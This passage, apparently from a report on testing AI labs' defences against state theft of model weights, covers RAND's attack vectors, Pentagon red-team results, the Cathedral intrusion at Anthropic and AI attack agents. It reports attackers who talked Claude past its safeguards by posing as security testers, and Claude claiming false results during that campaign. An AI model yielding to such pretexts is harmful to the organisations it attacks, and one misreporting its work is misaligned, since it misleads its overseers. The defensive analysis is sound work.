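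| Physical access (7) | Reaching sensitive machines; planting portable devices; getting past entry controls; defeating protections built into hardware | Getting at devices kept in other places; an armed break-in | A military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Vendors that hold the lab's information, if they agree | Tampered services and equipment; tampered outside code | |
| Human intelligence (5) | | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates; pressure on the organisation; access that the lab itself has approved | |

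On this count, a hired team can carry out 22 of the vectors and stand in for 15, so the only one beyond it is a military takeover. The count overstates how closely the team can imitate a state, because its lawful methods are often milder than a state's. A tester may trick an employee over the phone but may not threaten her. An armed break-in is in the third column only because guards can rehearse their response to one, and a rehearsal doesn't test the doors. Some placements are also debatable. For example, a specialist could measure the signals that a lab's machines leak, but a spy could record them from a neighbouring building for a year.

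The thief also has to get the weights out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that draws on 21 experts, lists three routes: the main network, the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, and covert channels. A hired team can test the first two by trying to send out a file of random numbers as large as the weights. Covert channels are harder to test because a team can only try the ones it thinks of.

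### Where RAND's experts disagreed

RAND asked its experts to score how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The hypothetical target was an average technology company with defences at SL1. Eight of the 38 vectors were rated likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. A lab needs measures against those eight only if it wants to stop states. A hired team can probably only imitate most of them rather than carry them out, since the obvious candidates need a state's money or powers. If so, the team is weakest at the attacks that distinguish states from other attackers.

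The scores are rough. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of numbers, so RAND settled on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about the less capable attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Six of the 32 worked on information security for national-security agencies, and the others may never have seen a top-level operation firsthand.

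The experts' opinions varied little on the first four categories in the table, which are ordinary digital break-ins, but a great deal on unusual access, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They differed especially over leaked signals and large stocks of zero-days. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

By the count above, a hired team can carry out 12 of the 15 vectors in the four categories on which the experts agreed, but only 6 of the 18 in the four categories on which they were most divided. This is unfortunate, because a real attempt would be most useful where experts can't agree on whether an attack is feasible.

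### What the Pentagon's own testers report

The US Defense Department has spent years trying to imitate state attackers. Its test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), pays for red teams to attack military networks during major exercises and reports the results to Congress. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal year 2022, which draws on 49 assessments, described a "large gap" between what advanced attackers could do and what the department's red teams could emulate.

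DOT&E gave several reasons. The red teams had too little time on the networks, too few tools, and deficient techniques. The rules of engagement were unrealistic, and nobody planned a coherent campaign from beginning to end. Commanders seldom permitted realistic effects that would stress their staff, and they prioritized training goals over a realistic threat.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* chapter for 2019 already described this widening gap and warned that unrepresentative tests may give people "a false sense of confidence". Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter from March 2026 still asked for more red-team staff, and for testers who know more about cloud systems and AI-based attacks.

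In one 2022 result, red teams at two or more headquarters could not break in or move around even after someone had given them access to the network. The networks may have been very well defended, or they may only have been too well defended for these red teams, and a state might still have succeeded. RAND lists US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among the heavily protected organisations that have still suffered severe breaches.

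This is probably the best public evidence on the question, because DOT&E watched the exercises instead of asking people for their opinions. But the detailed reports are classified, DOT&E has an interest in more money for testing, and the exercises tested whether a military mission could continue under attack, not whether someone could steal a file. Commercial testers may also be better than the military's. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for 2023 reports that the red teams had lost many of their most experienced operators over several years and could not match private-sector salaries. Some of those operators presumably now work for the firms a lab would hire.

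A hired team doesn't need to imitate a state perfectly to find a lab's ordinary weaknesses. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the start-up Cathedral Systems said in late October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact details and basic account records. Three researchers at another small firm, Hacktron AI, said they had got into some of OpenAI's internal systems in July with an AI model's help, and OpenAI thanked them for sharing what they found. Small private teams can evidently get far into a leading lab's systems. The differences between a hired team and a state matter more once a lab has fixed the weaknesses that such teams can find.

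### Flaws that a state has already paid for

Besides having a stock of zero-days, a state may already have access to a lab's systems. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants". A foreign service that works the same way might have placed an implant in a lab's equipment before the lab trained the model that the service wants to steal.

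The best substitute for the zero-days is Nevo's set of cards, each of which gets the red team past one layer of security, but the lab has to decide how many to give. RAND wants four independent layers at SL4, so a team with four cards doesn't have to defeat any of them itself. A team with three cards has to defeat only one, and the result depends on which one. It would be fairer to run the last stage four times and use the three cards on a different set of layers each time, so that the team has to attack every layer itself.

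Cards are also unfair to the defenders, because a real exploit can crash a program or leave traces in a log that an alert analyst might notice, whereas a declared success leaves no evidence. The red team could partly make up for this by leaving a small, realistic trace each time it plays a card. It would have to guess what the trace should look like, because a state's tools may be unlike anything the defenders have seen. DOT&E's working group on red-team tools has dealt with a simpler version of this problem by helping to develop software that changes the tools' signatures so that virus scanners don't recognise them.

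### Months against years

Six testers working through the 12-week attack phase of a TIBER-EU test put in 72 person-weeks. An OC4 operation, as RAND defines it, has 100 people working for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, so the hired team puts in about 1.4 percent as much work. The lab would have to hire more than 430 testers to match that effort in 12 weeks. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for several years, and six testers would put in less than 0.1 percent as much work.

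These figures exaggerate the difference, because a state spends much of its effort learning things that a lab can tell its testers. AI agents that do some of the testers' work could narrow the difference further. But an attacker also gains from waiting, and hiring more testers can't make up for that. A spy with undetected access can wait until an engineer moves to a more sensitive team, a new data centre opens or an administrator makes a mistake. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent attackers remain undiscovered for years.

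DOT&E's ordinary exercises last one or two weeks, but in 2023 it also ran a "persistent" operation of about six months, in which three red teams operated on networks at several headquarters. These teams could explore slowly, widen their access and then hand it over to the red team in the main exercise.

A lab could copy this arrangement by having a small team spend a year getting in quietly and a larger team continue from wherever the small one had got to. That would cost much less than keeping a full team at work all year. It would show what happens after the defenders have deleted their old logs only if the lab keeps logs for less than a year, and the control team would have to keep the exercise secret for much longer. A standing contract has a different weakness, which is that the defenders gradually learn the firm's habits and can catch it more easily than they would a new opponent.

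### Coercion, recruitment and planted staff

To simulate a bribed or blackmailed engineer, a lab usually lends the red team an employee's account. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone at the company with access to its code could also see the details of many unrelated projects, including sensitive ones, because most of the code was in a single repository. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the repository doesn't contain the model weights. A red team with a junior engineer's account could check both statements within days.

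Giving testers an employee's account doesn't test how an attacker would recruit that employee, which may not require threats. According to ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, US prosecutors said in 2024 that an engineer Google hired in 2019 had begun copying hundreds of files to a personal account about two years earlier. Within weeks of the first copying, an early-stage Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. A jury convicted him in January 2026, Reuters reports. A tester using such an employee's account has his access, but not the trust he built with colleagues over years.

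The lab could imitate a planted candidate by sending a tester with an invented career through its normal hiring process. This would test the interviews and background checks, but testers can't forge official papers, whereas a state can support a false career with real documents, real former employers and years of preparation. A tester who passes the interview may also never get access to anything important before the exercise ends.

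#### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record private conversations in an executive conference room. No court had tested the allegation at the time. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, the authorities had not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.

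AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, a recorder was found in the conference room on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Investigators believe someone put it there about two days earlier, according to National Herald. Cameras elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Security staff later found a second recorder in a bag he had left unattended.

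He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a later court filing described by Reuters, he looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI dismissed him. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

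If the allegations are true, this attack did not involve the servers that hold the weights, so an exercise whose only goal was to reach the weights would have missed it, even though executives discussed research and dealings with government agencies in that room. Few exercises would include anything like it. The flags in a TIBER-EU test are attached to computer systems, and CBEST tests may leave out physical attacks altogether. A red team that hid a working recorder would also risk committing the offence prosecutors charged the engineer with, since the lab's managers can't consent on behalf of everyone who speaks in the room.

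A red team could hide a dummy device with no microphone and count the days until someone found it. It could also run similar searches for executives' calendars and meeting rooms from an ordinary engineer's account, and see whether anyone asked why. Both tests are cheap and lawful. If the investigators' dates are right, OpenAI's staff found the alleged recorder in about two days, which would be a good result in such a test. But one discovery is little evidence of how many devices a lab fails to find, and a dummy can't show whether colleagues would report an engineer who was repeatedly near a room he had no reason to visit.

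### Suppliers and hardware

A foreign service can alter a device before it reaches the lab, or put harmful code in a software package the lab will later install. A hired team can't lawfully do either if it would endanger the supplier's other customers, but it can test a milder version inside the lab. Staff on the control team could slip a harmless, secretly marked device into a delivery, or a marked package into the lab's internal copy of outside software, and see whether the checks on arrival catch it. Some attack hardware is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

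A test in which inspectors look for a marked cable checks the lab's inspections but not the factory. If someone has altered a chip's design, the lab may have no practical way to see the change, and the cable test doesn't measure that risk. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends going further up the chain and attacking the "software factories" where contractors build military programs, as well as the relevant supply chains.

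Suppliers can also refuse to be tested. In 2022 DOT&E complained that the Defense Department's contracts with cloud companies did not let it test the companies' infrastructure independently, even though the department was moving classified data there. By 2023 new contracts and a new law required such tests, but limited access had still prevented them. An AI lab that rents its computers has much less bargaining power than the department. The lab can instead assume that attackers have already compromised the cloud company, and give the red team the access that one of the company's administrators would have. This shows what such an administrator could steal, but not how hard it would be for a spy to become one.

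*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation for the company Gladstone AI, covers much that an ordinary network test leaves out. It examines the physical security, hardware supply chains, leaked signals, software supply chains and energy supply of data centres, as well as the staff, cybersecurity and electromagnetic emissions of the labs. Unlike DOT&E's findings, its findings don't rest on a published series of exercises that others could compare. Harris and Harris also removed some text from the public version and randomised the length of each gap, so readers can't tell how much is missing. A lab could still use the list of subjects to check the scope of an exercise, by asking its red team which of them the exercise will leave out.

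### What the law puts out of bounds

A lab can consent to attacks only on what it controls, which doesn't include an engineer's home, her husband's phone or the telephone company that carries her calls. A foreign service may try all three. RAND assumes that the attacker is foreign and working in secret, and warns that labs will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

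Volunteers and staged targets can make up for some of this. An engineer could agree to a test of her home network, if everyone else who uses it agrees too. The lab could leave a prepared laptop in a hotel room during a conference and check it afterwards for tampering by the red team. To stand in for a wiretap, the lab could give the testers a copy of the traffic on one of its lines and ask what they can learn from it. In each case, though, the lab chooses the target. A spy would look for the least careful person on the team, and volunteers are likely to be more careful than their colleagues.

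Clients, as well as the law, limit what a hired team can test. DOT&E's 2025 report lists off-limits networks and subsystems among that year's limitations on cyber testing. A lab in the middle of a training run will be tempted to exclude systems too, and those may well be the ones a state most wants to reach.

### Methods that nobody outside knows

RAND assumes that states have attack vectors that security experts haven't discovered, and it catalogues many past methods that states developed years or decades before anyone else found them. A red team can't use methods it doesn't know about. Officials could describe some of them to a team with clearances, but DOT&E reported in both 2022 and 2023 that the high classification of intelligence about advanced adversaries prevented even the military's testers from fully emulating those adversaries.

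A lab can still test what would happen if an unknown method worked. The control team declares that one layer has failed, gives no reason, and lets the red team continue. This resembles playing a card, except that nobody has to believe a particular flaw exists. The lab can do the same with safeguards it would never expect to fail, such as the encryption on a link between two buildings or the loyalty of a security guard.

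Such a test still depends on how well the lab understands its own defences, because the control team can only declare a layer to have failed if it knows that the lab relies on it. An unfamiliar method may be dangerous because it exploits an assumption that nobody thought to write down, for instance that a machine with no network connection can't send anything out. People from other fields, such as radio engineers or former intelligence officers, may spot more of these assumptions than a team of network specialists, but nobody can say how many they would miss.

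## What AI attack agents change: the Anthropic case

A red team probably can't use AI agents to learn which methods a foreign service keeps secret, but the agents can do much of the ordinary work that six testers have no time for. An attack agent is a language model that runs hacking tools and uses each result to decide what to try next. In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The two companies disagree about what happened and what it means, but they agree on enough to make the case worth studying.

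### In through a supplier's software

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a defunct US cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral in 2026. It sells AI security tools to the government and companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on a *Washington Post* report of 26 October, reports that Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information by exploiting flaws in business software that Anthropic uses but did not write. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s report, describes the software as commercial software for administrative and sales tasks, which many other companies also use. Cathedral said it had told the suppliers about the flaws, and it has withheld the suppliers' names for security reasons.

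Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty, so Anthropic had not commissioned this attack or set its goal.

The 12-hour figure excludes several days that, according to Anthropic, the researchers first spent trying and failing to break into the company's own software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that humans made those failed attempts and that the agents then succeeded. But Tangermann's (2026) *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Yildirim and 凤凰网 describe only a change of target, from Anthropic's own software to its suppliers'. Even if TechRadar is right, the attackers and the target changed at the same time, so nobody can tell which change led to the success. Playtech.ro's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* points out that too little technical detail is public to work out how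 much the agents did alone.

### What Cathedral reached and what Anthropic noticed

Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers, and Slack messages, including some in which staff discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had got into a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these systems contained some business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It also said the researchers had not reached its model weights, its source code or users' conversations with Claude.

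Nothing public indicates that Cathedral was looking for the weights. Their safety in this case is therefore little evidence about the defences around them.

A spy seeking research secrets might be quite happy with what Cathedral got, since a meeting transcript contains much of what a hidden recorder would pick up. The salaries and job offers would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach and how much to offer them. Anthropic is right that Cathedral did not reach the most valuable file, but in an exercise aimed at insights, the Slack messages would have counted as a serious loss.

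Anthropic's defenders caught at least some of the intrusion, while those at the federal agency that CISA attacked missed theirs entirely. A spokesperson told the *Post*, as quoted by Tangermann, that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that it shut off the access the same day. That is a good response by the standards of the public cases, but the statement leaves open how much activity the monitoring missed and how long the agents had been inside when the first alert came. "The same day" could also mean the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and the first would be much more impressive.

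A fast response protects some targets better than others. An attacker copying terabytes of weights over a slow connection would end up with almost nothing if the lab cut the connection within a day, but an attacker reading Slack would keep whatever they had already read.

Anthropic also told federal officials about the break-in and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The reliability of that statement depends on the quality of the logs, some of which the suppliers presumably hold.

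### The dispute over rules and meaning

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the company's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because a tester can look at very little data and still leave some of its actions out of the report. A lab needs a full account so that it can close every entrance the tester opened and avoid mistaking a real intruder's traces for the tester's.

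AI agents make it harder for testers to account for what they did. A human tester can usually reconstruct an afternoon's work from memory and notes, but a group of agents may try thousands of things in that time. A bounty could require testers to hand over a complete log of their agents' commands, recorded on a system the testers can't edit. With such a log, Anthropic and Cathedral might have settled most of their argument.

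Cathedral and Anthropic also disagree about national security. Cathedral wrote in its draft that there was a serious disconnect between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral was exaggerating. An unnamed senior Trump administration official sided with Cathedral, reasoning that if a few young people with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. A leading intelligence service could surely do what Cathedral did. But the official also compared the material Anthropic controls to nuclear weapons, a comparison that fits the weights of a dangerous model much better than a list of sales contacts.

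Both companies have a stake in how the break-in is described. Cathedral sells defences against this sort of attack and, according to the same official, had recently signed security contracts with three federal agencies. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had applied to sell shares to the public only hours before the news came out, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*, so it had good reason to want the break-in to look minor.

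The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that connecting outside applications to a company's systems creates risks everywhere that are hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better. His assessment seems fair, and it supports part of what each side claims.

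### How much the case proves

As a test of Anthropic's security against state attackers, the exercise lacked nearly everything European supervisors ask for in security tests of banks, including scenarios, flags and a control team. Cathedral picked the targets that suited it, as bug bounty hunters do.

The flaws were also ordinary. Several security researchers told *The Independent* that this was a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack. Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, had already criticised the company for relying on conventional business software. The people who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026 apparently didn't need sophisticated methods either. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken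 from Mercor, an AI training company.

The case is more informative about who can find such paths. It is better evidence that an attacker can get from outside a leading lab to its internal discussions quickly than that it can do so cheaply or with a small team. Cathedral was months old, and it spent several days on failed attempts and half a day on the successful one. That is less time than RAND allows even for an OC2 operation, in which one capable person works for several weeks. But Cathedral had raised $160 million, and nobody has published what it spent on this attack or how many people supervised the agents.

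RAND's security levels concern the weights, so a break-in to sales and personnel systems doesn't show that Anthropic fell short of any particular level. It does raise the question of how far to extend the rule that suppliers who can reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab itself. If Slack messages about advanced models count as sensitive, the rule would cover the maker of any sales or scheduling tool that an attacker could use to reach them, and few of those companies could meet it. The lab could instead disconnect the tools from Slack or keep research discussions out of it.

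### Attackers already have such agents

Real attackers were using AI agents a year before Cathedral's report. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a speed no human team could match.

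The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. An agent can't easily distinguish a red team from a spy, because both request the same actions. Anthropic has a programme that relaxes Claude's safeguards for vetted security professionals, which should give honest testers an advantage. They lose this advantage if attackers can talk their way past the safeguards or get an equally good model elsewhere.

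During the campaign, Claude sometimes claimed false results or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its work. Anthropic's report also advertises Claude, because it implies that Chinese spies found the model good enough to use. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) notes that such disclosures make the company that publishes them look good, and that critics found this one vague.

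Later cases involve less prominent attackers. Yildirim, citing Reuters, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents running on Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to attack more than 1,200 websites over several weeks, and broke into more than 100. A success rate of about 8 percent is enough for a hacker who doesn't care which websites he gets into, but it would be poor for an intelligence service that wants one lab's newest model. Low-effort attacks on many targets therefore probably help criminals more than spies.

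Agents may matter most in the lower classes of RAND's scale, which measures an operation partly by its people and time. One skilled person with good agents might do the work of the ten professionals RAND describes. A leading state already has the people, and it can also do things an agent can't do from a keyboard, such as recruiting an engineer or altering a shipment of hardware.

This also limits how far agents can help a hired team resemble a state. If agents multiply everyone's work by ten, six testers still do only about 1.4 percent as much work as an OC4 operation. The testers come closer to matching the state only if they get better agents than it does, or if extra work stops finding anything new. Extra work seems quite likely to stop finding anything new in the ordinary digital part of an attack, because a company has a finite number of login pages and forgotten servers.

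### Cheap tests and expensive people

On an optimistic reading, a lab can now attack its own systems all the time. If an agent can find a path to internal messages in 12 hours, a lab could run its agents every night and after each large change to its systems. Rerunning software costs less than paying people to repeat the same checks, which they may also resent.

But even if agents cut the attack phase of a CBEST test from 14 weeks to one day, the other phases would still take 20 weeks. A lab could save time by reusing the same goals and scenarios in later tests, at the risk of testing against an outdated picture of state attackers.

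Someone also has to check what the agents find. Anthropic has had this problem with Project Glasswing, which lets researchers use its most capable models to look for flaws in widely used software. By 8 October 2026 the project had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from the project and had analysed 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

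Glasswing's difficulties probably overstate the problem for red-teaming, because an agent that attacks a live system can prove a flaw is real by getting in, while one that reads source code can only argue that it is. But a real attacker can test flaws the same way and needs only one path that works, while the lab's staff have to deal with all of them.

Agents on live systems also need close supervision. Claude models broke into real organisations during cyber tests that Anthropic reviewed with Irregular, and PBS reports that two of the three victims had not noticed. A control team that speaks to human testers once a day would be too slow to stop an agent that strayed into a supplier's network. The lab would need technical limits on where the agents can go, but those limits will tend to keep them away from the paths between organisations that a spy might use.

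Nightly tests may also lead the blue team to assume that the next alert is another simulation. The lab could tell them to treat every alert as real, but they would then investigate many false alarms. Rare, secret exercises still give better evidence of how people react to an intruder, so continuous testing seems more useful as an addition to them than as a replacement.

### How soon a test goes out of date

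On a pessimistic reading, attackers also search faster, so last year's test is worth less than it used to be. The people who publish software flaws are already acting on this belief. For serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix the flaw before making it public (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic made the change because the old deadlines assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees more rediscovery as models improve.

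Google's Project Zero is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Google's threat researchers found an exposed server on which an attacker had built a system for finding flaws and developing exploits for them.

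Attackers may exploit a flaw very soon after it becomes known. Hiner cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers exploit 88 percent of known flaws within two days. The figure comes from a vendor, and it presumably covers only flaws that attackers do exploit. Even so, a lab that relies on its annual exercise to find an unpatched server will find it far too late.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the optimistic and pessimistic readings can both be true. Suppose new attack paths keep appearing at a lab, each test finds every open path, and the lab closes them at once. If tests are *T* years apart and an attacker finds each path at a constant rate of *μ* a year, the chance that the attacker finds a given new path before the next test is 1 − (1 − e^(−*μT*))/(*μT*).

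| Time between tests | Attacker needs a year on average | Attacker needs three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 75% |
| Three months | 12% | 37% |
| One month | 4% | 15% |

The risk depends only on the product *μT*, so testing four times as often exactly offsets a fourfold increase in the attacker's speed. If agents speed up both sides equally, the lab is no worse off, provided it does test more often. If it still tests once a year, a fourfold increase in the attacker's speed raises its risk from 37 to 75 percent.

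The model understates the attacker's chance of success, because no test finds every path and agents can't test most of what a recruited employee might do. Its least realistic assumption is probably that repairs are instant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives some idea of how much repair work one lab can face. If the lab tests every three months against the faster attacker but takes another three months to close each path, the attacker's chance rises from 37 to 77 percent. That is slightly worse for the lab than testing once a year and making the repairs the same day.

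## Whether findings become fixes

Fixes take time partly because a red team reports what it did, and the lab still has to work out what to change. After the invented exercise, the lab could block the repair company's login the same afternoon, but it would also have to find out why the company could read internal documents and whether other suppliers can too.

### From the report to a plan

The lab starts by tracing each finding to its cause, usually by asking "why" several times. The researcher who could still open an old project's files, for example, had access because nobody at the lab had the job of removing it. A list of controls, such as the 262 that RAND proposes for SL3, can help the lab find the cause. If a control was missing, the lab has to add it. If it was in place and failed, the lab has to find out why, and may learn that staff were working around it.

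The lab then rates each finding by how far it would help an attacker get. Ordinary severity ratings consider one flaw at a time, so a login that gives access to a few internal documents would get a low rating. But if a spy could use those documents to choose which researchers to recruit, the lab should treat the login as urgent. A serious flaw can wait if it is on a machine that an attacker couldn't use to get any further.

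Each finding also needs an owner, a deadline and a budget. The owner must be able to change the system, and often works outside the security team. Security staff can ask for a limit on copying the weights, but the engineers who run the storage system have to build it, and researchers have to put up with it. The budget should cover researchers' time as well as money, and someone senior enough to weigh one against the other needs to approve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals that includes preventing the theft of its models, says that many of these goals need large company-wide efforts.

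The findings go into the risk register, the lab's list of known risks and what it has decided to do about each. If the lab decides not to fix a finding, a named manager should sign the decision and set a date to reconsider it, or the finding will be forgotten.

Finally, the red team attacks again, because a completed repair ticket doesn't prove that the hole is closed. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that follow-up checks during a recent repair drive showed a gap between the patches engineers had merged into the code and the fixes running across the company's machines. OpenAI now wants to keep an issue open until someone has checked the live system.

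The same account suggests that sorting findings and matching them to owners is a large part of the work of fixing them. OpenAI put more than 250 people on the drive, covering over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents did much of the sorting and wrote the patches. They identified 37 percent of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 percent in a running system. Teams accepted 90.6 percent of the agents' assignments of issues to owners. OpenAI gives no total for the findings and uses the account to promote its own security products, so the figures are weak evidence of how secure the company became.

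### Removing the kind of hole

If a red team finds a password in a shared file, the lab can fix that one flaw by changing the password. To eliminate this type of flaw, it would have to give staff a secure place to keep passwords, search for others already saved in files, and stop people from saving new ones there. This takes longer, and part of the work is ongoing.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a similar aim for software in *The Defender's Window*. He says the company is training its models to write more secure code and hopes to eliminate some classes of flaw from new code. The company would still have to find the flaws in old code.

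Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several broader repairs. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and retired old infrastructure. Engineers who close exits one at a time have to know about each one, but blocking by default also stops a thief from using an exit that nobody at the lab had thought of, as long as the block holds.

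### When the alarm worked and people didn't respond

Detection failures are harder to patch. In the invented exercise, the monitoring system worked, but nobody followed up on its alert. A programmer could make the alert more prominent, but that won't help much if the analysts have more alerts than they can read.

Suppose the night analyst receives 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift and needs ten minutes for each. She can deal with 48, so 72 go to the day shift, which has its own alerts to deal with. The lab could hire a second night analyst, which would still leave 24 alerts, and could also tune the system to raise fewer false alarms. Either way, somebody has to be responsible for each unread alert when the shifts change, and the staff need to practise the handover.

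Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring the company's models during training and tests. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system monitors models rather than intruders, but a lab could apply the same rule to a suspicious login. The lab would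 need enough staff on call at all hours and would have to accept some unnecessary interruptions.

### The four findings of the invented exercise

The control team now has to turn its four findings into a plan. The table is for an invented lab with 400 researchers, and the figures for their time are also invented.

| Finding | Quick fix | Lasting fix | Cost in researchers' time | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
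| A supplier's login opened the document system | Limit that login to the booking page | Give outside accounts no access by default, and an end date | None | Testers try the logins of three other suppliers |
| An engineer forgot a nightly copy of the weights | Delete the copy and stop the nightly job | Let the store send copies only to registered, logged servers, and search for other copies | 20 hours a week: ten requests with a two-hour wait each | An insider tries to copy the decoy to an unregistered server |
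| Nobody followed up an alert | Investigate the old alert and remind both shifts | Add a night analyst, cut false alarms, and give each open alert an owner | 5 hours a week: 30 ten-minute calls to check whether a login was genuine | Testers repeat the suspicious login on several nights, without warning |
| A researcher kept access to an old project | Remove that researcher's access | End access automatically when a project ends or a person moves, unless a manager renews it | 8 hours a week: 15 minutes per researcher each quarter | Testers try the accounts of 20 people who changed projects |

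The lasting fixes take about 33 hours of researchers' time a week, which is less than one full-time researcher out of 400. A two-hour wait for approval hardly matters on most days, but on the evening before a deadline it may lead a researcher to make an unofficial copy, which is what caused the lab's original problem. The retest should therefore take place during a busy week.

The supplier's login and the researcher's account both had rights they didn't need. Requiring a stated purpose and an end date for every right would address both problems with one change. A team that works through the table row by row could easily build two separate systems instead.

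#### Where the routes meet

Fixing findings strictly in order of severity can also be a mistake. Suppose the lab searches for other copies of the weights and finds them on three more servers, all in daily use. Researchers, engineers and a contractor's staff can each reach all three servers, so an attacker has nine routes (three kinds of account times three servers). Securing each server takes a month. If the lab starts with the most dangerous server, the attacker still has six routes after one month and three after two.

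The lab could instead spend the first month building a gateway that sits between staff computers and the servers and admits only approved people on approved machines. All nine routes would then pass through one point that the lab controls. The gateway might not have appeared on a list ordered by severity, because the red team reports the flaws it used, and the lack of a gateway isn't a flaw in any single server.

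Starting with the gateway gives the lab some protection sooner, but the lab would still have to secure the servers, since otherwise one flaw in the gateway would reopen all nine routes. RAND wants two independent layers at SL3 for this reason. To find a point like the gateway, the lab needs a map of the routes. Brockman says OpenAI continuously uses its models to look for possible attack paths.

### What happened at the Pentagon and at British banks

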